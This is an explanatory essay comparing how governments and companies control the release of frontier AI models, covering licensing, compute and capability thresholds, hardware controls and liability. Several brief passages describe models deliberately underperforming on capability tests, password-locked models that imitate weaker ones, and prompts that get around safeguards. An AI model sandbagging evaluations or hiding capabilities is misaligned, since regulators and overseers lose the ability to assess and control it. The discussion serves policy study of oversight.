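# Controls on the release of frontier AI models: licensing, voluntary commitments and case-by-case intervention compared

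## What a release control is

A release control is any rule, promise or government act that decides whether, when or to whom a developer releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Release means giving access to anyone outside the developer, whether a few selected partners, paying customers or the public. The controls that governments argue about mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and until recently largely decided for themselves when one was ready. By July 2026 that had changed enough that *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) listed governments alongside chips, data and engineering talent among the constraints on the most powerful models.

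### Models, weights and access

A developer trains a model by running it over enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of creating the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars, and the cost of using a finished one at a tiny fraction of that. Far more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to make one.

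Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on their own servers. A user types a request into a chat window, or a customer's software sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the answer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023), who runs OpenAI, gave two reasons for this approach: the weights stay with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff can watch for misuse and act on it. They can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off. These controls are imperfect because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

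The alternative is to publish the weights for download. Anyone can then copy the model, modify it and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and nobody can recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues still think open release is generally valuable, because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. They worry about the narrow class of models with dangerous capabilities. Weights can leak even when a developer limits who receives them. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

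### Where a government can step in

A model goes through training, use inside the company, access for selected partners, general release and sometimes withdrawal. A government could act at any of these points. At the training stage, it could require developers to report large training runs or to get a permit for them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that such a permit might depend on security against theft and on a risk assessment before the run begins. As precedents, they cite US rules that require a special certificate for testing experimental aircraft and require most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government.

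Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders cannot see it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, managers were so worried about damage to internal systems that they held a 24-hour review first, which they had never done before. Selected partners got access next. Withdrawal, the last stage, works only if the model runs on the company's servers.

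Release became the usual control point for practical reasons. Before training, nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do, and particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow (researchers dispute how suddenly). Once training ends, the model can be tested, and few people are yet in a position to misuse it. A control imposed after the model is released for download comes too late. Governments also already control medicines this way, allowing companies to sell them only after testing, and Anderljung and colleagues draw that comparison.

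A check at release may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers use models internally and hire outside workers to test them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Any decision made at release also has to be provisional, because earlier tests cannot settle what a model can do. Users later discover new prompting methods, connect the model to other software, or train it further on their own data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some abilities come to light only after a million people have used a model.

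Another approach is to regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM told US senators in May 2023 that the law should apply "at the point of risk", where the technology meets society, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. On this view, a hiring tool and a medical tool need different rules even if the same model runs both. This works when the users are identifiable firms in known industries. It works much less well against criminals or hostile states, who do not identify themselves to regulators, and this is the main reason proposals for frontier models focus on the developer.

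### The instruments

Governments and companies can choose from six main instruments. These differ in whether they bind the company and in whether they apply a general rule or settle a single case.

| Instrument | How it works | Binding? | General rule or single decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The law bans an activity, such as releasing a model, for anyone without a permit from a public authority | Yes | General rule, with a decision on each application |
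| Mandatory preclearance | The law obliges developers to submit each model for review and wait for clearance before release | Yes | General rule, with a decision on each model |
| Disclosure law | The law makes developers publish or report safety information but requires no approval | Yes | General rule |
| Voluntary commitment | A company makes a public promise about safety or release that no law obliges it to make or keep | No | General rule, in the company's own words |
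| Government review by invitation | A government offers to examine models before release, and developers choose whether to take part | No | General offer, with a separate choice for each model |
| Case-by-case intervention | A government orders or asks one company to restrict, delay or withdraw a model, with no general rule that fixes the outcome in advance | An order is, a request is not | Single decision |

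Licensing and preclearance overlap. A regulator can license either the activity or the company. Licensing the release of one model at a time is the same as preclearance. A company licence, like a banking licence, lets the holder release several models without asking again, and the regulator's main threat is to revoke it.

A government can use instruments from opposite ends of the table together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes both President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites developers to submit models for review, and his administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model it had already released.

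### Three tests

Enforceability concerns what happens to a company that refuses to comply. It may face a fine, a court order, the loss of a permit, bad publicity or nothing at all. Timing matters as well as severity, since a fine comes after the release, while a licence requires the developer to qualify beforehand. In both cases the regulator has to know what the company is doing, so a severe penalty may deter less than its size suggests if the regulator has no power to inspect or demand records.

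Transparency depends on who can see the rules, the evidence and the decisions, and some of these can be public when others are not. A statute may be public while the test results go only to an agency, and an agency may decide without giving reasons. More openness is not always better, because details of how a model finds security flaws, or of how a company guards its weights, would help attackers.

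A control's effect on competition and innovation depends on who pays for compliance and what the control delays or prevents. Compliance costs that a large developer can easily afford can keep a small one out of the market. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, accept that it can entrench incumbents and that badly designed rules could slow safety research. Delay also harms users if the model would have helped them.

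### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It released a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. No government had asked it to withhold the model. In May it settled on what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time, so that people could study each, and share the biggest early with partners in AI and security research.

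OpenAI released the full weights about nine months after it first announced the model. By then, readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the final increase in size added little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. That result is equally consistent with caution having worked and with the danger never having been great, and a single trial could not show which explanation was right.

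The evidence is clearer that OpenAI's restraint delayed replication by only months. OpenAI had conceded at the start that other researchers could reproduce its results. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that it later knew of five other groups that had done so, and that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling did so in August 2019. Some groups did follow OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept back the large versions of their similar model, GROVER.

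Four years later the argument moved to Congress. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, The Washington Times (2023) reported. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he wanted a US or global agency to issue the licences. The AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for a new cabinet-level body. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then drew up a framework for a bill. The first of its five pillars, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a licensing regime under an independent body. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious, and thought licensing justified only for the highest-risk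 activities and possibly excessive for the models of 2023.

Altman's support did not last. Fortune (2025) called his May 2025 Senate testimony "worlds away" from what he had said two years earlier. By June 2026, Bhutia, in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*, described him as opposing approval before launch, while Amodei wanted governments to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety standards, as they do with aircraft.

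President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required disclosure (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most capable models report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. These provisions gave officials information but no power to stop a release. They lasted less than fifteen months, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House,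 *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The same skill can be used to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic therefore gave access, for defensive work only, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

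Anthropic, a private company, decided alone which organisations could use the strongest tool of its kind. No law required it to restrict access, and neither did its own published safety policy, according to a footnote in the system card. About a week later, OpenAI limited the release of a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a small group.

Restricting access left everyone outside the list without the tool. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations to the first 50 or so, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such capabilities to defend themselves. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. The same problem arose with GPT-2, but much more is now at stake. A company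 can hold back only its own model, which is a strong argument for involving governments.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the White House's change of course to alarm over Mythos. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) also calls the order a break with the administration's hands-off approach, but ties Mythos more directly to an earlier draft that Trump had backed away from. The order itself, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention Mythos. The evidence for the link is therefore news reporting, but the link is probably right, because the order singles out models by their cyber capabilities, which were what made Mythos alarming.

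## Which models are covered: compute, capability and company size

Governments decide which models a rule covers by cyber capability (Order 14409), training computation (Order 14110) or company size. California combines training computation with the developer's revenue. A rule's duties, however strict, don't apply to developers that fall outside its criteria.

A good trigger would track danger closely. Developers could tell whether a model would be covered before they spent money on training it, and outsiders could check whether it was. Compute gives developers good advance notice but is a weaker guide to danger than capability tests, which generally give less notice. Revenue is easy to check but has little to do with what a model can do.

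### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it in advance with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, N counts only the active ones.

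PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives a small example from the European Union: a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula gives the same figure. A frontier-sized model might have 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of California's 10^26. The same model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

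The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also include a method for estimating training compute from hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of peak, would take about 104 days to train the model above. An auditor with access to both sets of records could compare the two estimates.

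The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the developer can contest this, and that the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act. According to the Commission, whether a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose depends partly on a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP.

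California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. It has no procedure for rebutting the classification or for designating a smaller model as frontier. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if the Legislature enacts them.

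### How capable models stay under the line

A model below a compute threshold isn't necessarily weak. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to get frontier capabilities from such a model: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model after its first training, or use more computation when running the model.

Distillation reuses a large model by training a small one on its answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. One small model is weak evidence about frontier models, but at the same ratio, a copy of a 10^26 FLOP original would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both thresholds if the original's training compute isn't counted.

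The EU guidelines close part of this gap. When deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, the Commission counts the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute spent on distillation (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This is simple when one company makes both models, but a rival that collects answers through an API may not know how much compute the original took. SB 53 does not mention distillation.

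Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, raises a different problem because someone other than the original developer may do it. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the indicative test as whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model above, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Both thresholds are high for identifying significant changes, because fine-tuning can use far less than a third of the original compute and still remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

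California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward a model's total. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so a company that downloads an open-weight model above that threshold and adapts it with little compute appears to fall outside the law. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis. To be covered, the original model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

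None of these counts includes the computation used to run a model after training. A model may answer better if it reasons at length, or if the user runs it many times and keeps the best result. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each on the 400-billion-parameter model would take 8 × 10^19 FLOP, about one part in 450,000 of its training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in a system that uses more computation when it runs. Those two figures are illustrative, not measured. The EU threshold does not count computation in use, and neither did Order 14110.

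### How fast a threshold ages

Training methods and data also improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year. Suppose a capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP, and training efficiency improves g-fold a year. After t years the same capability takes 10^26 / g^t FLOP. Setting that equal to 10^25 gives g^t = 10, so:

t = ln(10) / ln(g)

Published estimates of g differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It measures how much capability rose with compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the training recipe stayed the same. It attributes frontier models' gains beyond that rise to better methods and data. Its central estimate is g ≈ 6, with a range from 1 to 50 across the three families.

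Anson Ho revisited the pace of algorithmic progress for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess, including the training that follows the main run, was about 10× per year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he said the figure might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of around 3× to 4× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher estimate by tracking which model has used the least training compute so far to reach each level of capability.

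| Source of the estimate | g per year | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, three estimates compared | 3 to 4 | 20 to 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 12 months |
| MIRI, catch-up estimate | 60 | 7 months |

MIRI's question is closest to a regulator's, because a regulator worries about the first cheap model with a dangerous skill. But its answer depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels, and Epoch AI warns that such trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models. Catch-up may also be slower because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a follower with a tenth of the compute may not get the full gain. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate, and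 a follower could use distillation to catch up faster. About a year seems a fair working figure, though Epoch AI's 80% interval runs from seven months to a little over three years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year (g = 10), a capability found only in models above California's threshold one year would be available at the EU's threshold the next year, and well below it the year after. Updating the thresholds through an annual review followed by legislation would probably be too slow.

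*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Bertuzzi had reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular reviews by regulators and experts.

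Reviews will not settle whether to raise or lower the compute threshold, because that depends on its purpose. It has to rise as training runs grow if the aim is to cover whichever models are currently the most advanced, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Lawmakers who talk about "frontier" risk often want both, and no single threshold can do both. Ansari proposes keeping compute as a first screen for deciding which models to examine more closely, which seems right as long as a regulator can also select models below the threshold.

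### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger covers models based on the dangerous things they can do. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

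A benchmark of this kind presumably scores models on tasks such as finding or exploiting a software flaw, but the order specifies neither the tasks nor the passing mark. Developers therefore can't calculate whether a model is covered, as they can for a compute threshold using C ≈ 6ND. They have to ask, and the order provides for a voluntary framework that lets them do so while the model is still under development. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

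Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to fail them and so stay below the threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hidden test content as particularly important for this reason, but still calls designing tests that withstand deliberate underperformance a very difficult open problem. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it evenly to competing companies.

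Even in an honest test, scores vary with the prompt, the surrounding software and the computation allowed per question, as Ho and colleagues note. A tester who uses a weak set-up will underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Benchmarks also go out of date, often within months, because they no longer separate new models once most of them score close to full marks. The agencies will have to keep writing harder tests, and a passing mark on a new test won't mean the same as it did on the old one.

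All of this requires access to the model, which a developer can decline to provide under the order. The EU has stronger formal powers, because the Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With tens of models above the threshold, a unit that size would have to choose which to examine closely.

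### Company size

SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute test. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a big company cannot avoid the revenue test by putting its model into a small subsidiary. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Developers that meet only the compute test must still issue a basic transparency report, but the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

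The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the aim as covering the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. Revenue suits that aim fairly well because it indicates which companies can afford a compliance department. It is also easier to verify than compute because it appears in tax and accounting records.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a model above 10^26 FLOP while having almost nothing to sell. The investors' money doesn't count as revenue, and a shareholder without control doesn't count as an affiliate. A laboratory funded by a foreign government may never have commercial revenue. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales jump in March stays in the lighter category until the following January.

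California's legislators anticipated part of this problem and wrote into the law a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. As training costs fall, that point gets closer. A developer counts as large only if it passes both tests, so the gaps in each test remain. A rich company with an efficient model below 10^26 operations is not covered, and a poor company with a huge model has only the basic duties.

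The scope is still under discussion. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices in implementing SB 53, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### Compute as a means of control

Governments can also monitor or stop a training run by controlling access to compute. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and many developers rent theirs from cloud providers. Governments can ask questions or refuse access through either the chipmakers or the cloud providers.

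Reporting is the mildest form, and it exists today in the EU. A developer must notify the Commission when its model meets the 10^25 threshold, and sometimes before training ends if it can foresee that the model will meet it. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice earlier, when the developer commits the resources for the run. The equivalent American duty ended when Order 14110 was revoked. That order also covered computing clusters that had fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Running at full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

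Reporting leaves regulators dependent on the developer's own figures. Ansari's hardware study finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them. Electricity use gives a rough check on a site's size, but it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation.

Cloud providers could supply better evidence. To bill customers, they already record which chips each one uses, for how long, and how the machines are connected. Researchers have trained classifiers that recognise AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Providers can also suspend accounts, and routinely do so for commercial reasons.

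Know-your-customer rules like those for banks would require cloud providers to establish who is renting a large cluster and why. Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, but that mandate ended when the order was revoked. SB 1047 would also have required customer checks, but it was vetoed. Egan and Heim have proposed a version in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could still avoid the checks by splitting a training run between several providers, moving to another country or buying its own chips.

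The same companies could monitor models in use, which would address part of the gap that training thresholds leave. Ansari examined 20 controls on use and found that 15 already have some supporting commercial technology, but none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than keeping a record of rented chips does.

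The strongest proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, builds licensing into the hardware. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. These guard processors exchange signed receipts to total the computation behind a model across thousands of chips. A training run above a set size continues only while the chips hold an unexpired cryptographic licence from an authority, which might be one government or a group of them. The authority stops a developer by declining to renew the licence rather than by sending a "stop" signal, which the chips' owner could block.

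No such chip exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has some of the necessary features, including keys fused in at manufacture and counters that track operations. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and an owner may be able to interfere with them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Older chips would keep working without a licence in the meantime. At the rates of efficiency gain above, a licence threshold chosen at the start of that period would be badly out of date by the end.

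## How licensing before release works

Under licensing, the developer of a model that crosses a set threshold must persuade a public authority to allow its release. Salvador (2024) designs such a regime in detail in *Certified Safe*, adapting the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. The regulator is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

### Developer, training run or model

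A developer licence covers the company as a whole, including its security and its record of reporting problems. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the United States to license frontier developers. Reddy points out that nuclear regulation targets reactor operators rather than individual components, and thinks AI rules should do the same. A developer licence suits models that are updated often, but a careful company can still produce a dangerous model without realising it.

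Officials decide on a training licence before there is a finished model to test, so they have to judge the developer's predictions and security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this licence with the approval regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Anderljung and colleagues see training licences as a useful complement to release licences because a model could be stolen before release.

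A release licence applies to one finished model and can be based on test results. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) separates permission to publish a model's weights from permission to offer it through an API. That seems sensible, since a regulator can accept weaker evidence for API access, which it can later withdraw. Salvador's design combines a training licence with a release licence.

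### From application to suspension

Salvador's process begins with informal talks and a report of how much compute the developer plans to use. Above 10^26 FLOP, the developer must apply for authorisation to train. In the application, the developer describes the model, its data and the training timetable, and shows that the data centre can resist theft. The developer also predicts the model's test scores at successive checkpoints (saved intermediate versions).

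A board of officials and independent experts checks these predictions. Developers have good reason to make them accurate, because overestimating a model's capability means paying for security they don't need, and underestimating it may lead the board to pause the training run. The board might do this, for instance, if a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training.

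During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans how to show that the model meets each one. Doing both at once saves months. The requirements depend on the planned use, so a model for a laboratory's own staff might face fewer tests for bias than a public chatbot.

After training, the developer runs the tests, using the best methods available to future users for drawing out bad behaviour. A test score may be enough to show whether the model meets a narrow requirement, but for a broader one the developer needs a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), quoting an earlier standard, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Safety cases began in the United Kingdom and have spread to industries including healthcare and high-rise building.

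In a safety case for a model with cyber skills, a developer might argue that the model rarely finds serious flaws unaided, that filters stop most requests to exploit such flaws, and that staff would spot a persistent attacker within hours. Test scores, red-team results and monitoring records would support these separate claims. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest claim, and everyone can see which parts need new evidence when the filters or the model change. Developers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

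The regulator also tests the model independently. In Salvador's design, it has full access to the weights, repeats a sample of the developer's experiments without revealing which ones, and keeps some of its own tests private. These checks matter because companies can cheat, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out when an employee defied his supervisors. Researchers have already built AI models that imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. A developer could also submit one model for testing and release another, which Salvador considers one of the hardest enforcement problems.

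Without a review deadline, officials could block a model by doing nothing. A 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new drug, and from 1962 it had 180 days. Its reviews now take six to ten months. For new nuclear reactors, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 sets a maximum of 18 months, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026). If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about thirtyfold in 18 months, so an AI regulator would need to work much faster.

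The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. If the application is approved by default, an overloaded agency will let through models that nobody has examined. If it is refused by default, the deadline does little to protect the developer.

When a model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or narrow the release so that the requirement no longer applies. Approval comes with a document listing the permitted uses and conditions such as monitoring, security and emergency shutdown procedures, and any other use is illegal.

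After release, the regulator and the developer retest the model with the latest techniques for drawing out its capabilities. The developer reports incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. The regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke its approval, much as the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft in early 2024 until inspectors had checked them. Suspension can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so control of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the decision before release.

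### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

US drug approval is an example of licensing based on evidence collected in stages. A company needs permission for each phase of its human trials, and the later phases involve thousands of patients. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. In response, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After the thalidomide tragedy, it also required evidence of effectiveness.

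Aircraft certification sets precise requirements, each with a matching test. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32. An AI regulator could likewise add a condition for a model with a new ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that industry leaders supported federal aviation rules in 1926 because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without them.

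Nuclear licensing requires separate permissions to build and to operate a facility. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) observes that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with set safeguards, whereas AI has no comparable scale. It proposes one, along with independent examiners stationed inside AI companies, as at large banks and nuclear plants. Guerra and Khlaaf examine recent initiatives that would loosen established nuclear safety practices to speed up construction.

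Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that nuclear comparisons raise false expectations and distract from practical rules for each sector. They mainly criticize the comparison with international weapons control, so their argument applies less to borrowing a licensing procedure. But all three comparisons fail in some important ways.

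An approved drug keeps the same molecule, but a model keeps changing after release, often because its developer is fixing a safety problem. If every fix needed a new licence, users would be left with the faulty version until the licence was granted. Salvador would let the developer notify the regulator and make the change while the model stays in use. If the change is significant, a sample of tests would be repeated. That is reasonable for small fixes, but a long series of them could add up to a substantially different model.

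AI harms are also harder to test for. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, but a tester cannot run a trial of terrorist attacks. Rare failures need enormous numbers of tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3/n

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million tests in a row without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like the ones tested, and attackers look for requests that nobody tried.

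Standards are also immature. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. Existing AI standards deal almost entirely with a company's processes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in an OpenAI policy blueprint, including tests for severe risks, depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. A legislature could create a licensing agency quickly, but the agency would have few standards to measure models against.

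### Why act before harm occurs

A government could instead let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. An advantage is that companies usually know their products best and can choose their precautions accordingly. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; journal version 1984) compares liability with safety rules on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

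A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts much of this into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. The best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)h

Under liability, victims sue with probability q, and the company can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses the level of care that minimises

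x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose a model could cause $500 billion of harm, its developer has $50 billion in assets, and victims would sue half the time. The developer would take only as much care as if the harm were $25 billion, a twentieth of the actual harm.

Regulation avoids this problem because a company must meet the standard regardless of how much it could pay in damages. But in Shavell's model the regulator can't tell which companies pose the greatest risk, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation works better than liability if q or y is low enough, or if the companies are similar enough.

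Frontier AI probably meets the first condition for the worst harms. Reddy argues that liability for nuclear accidents works because people can trace the harm back to the reactor. But if a model's answers contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps, victims will struggle to prove that the model contributed. Licensing may also reduce the problem of the uniform standard, since a regulator with only a few models to review can set requirements for each.

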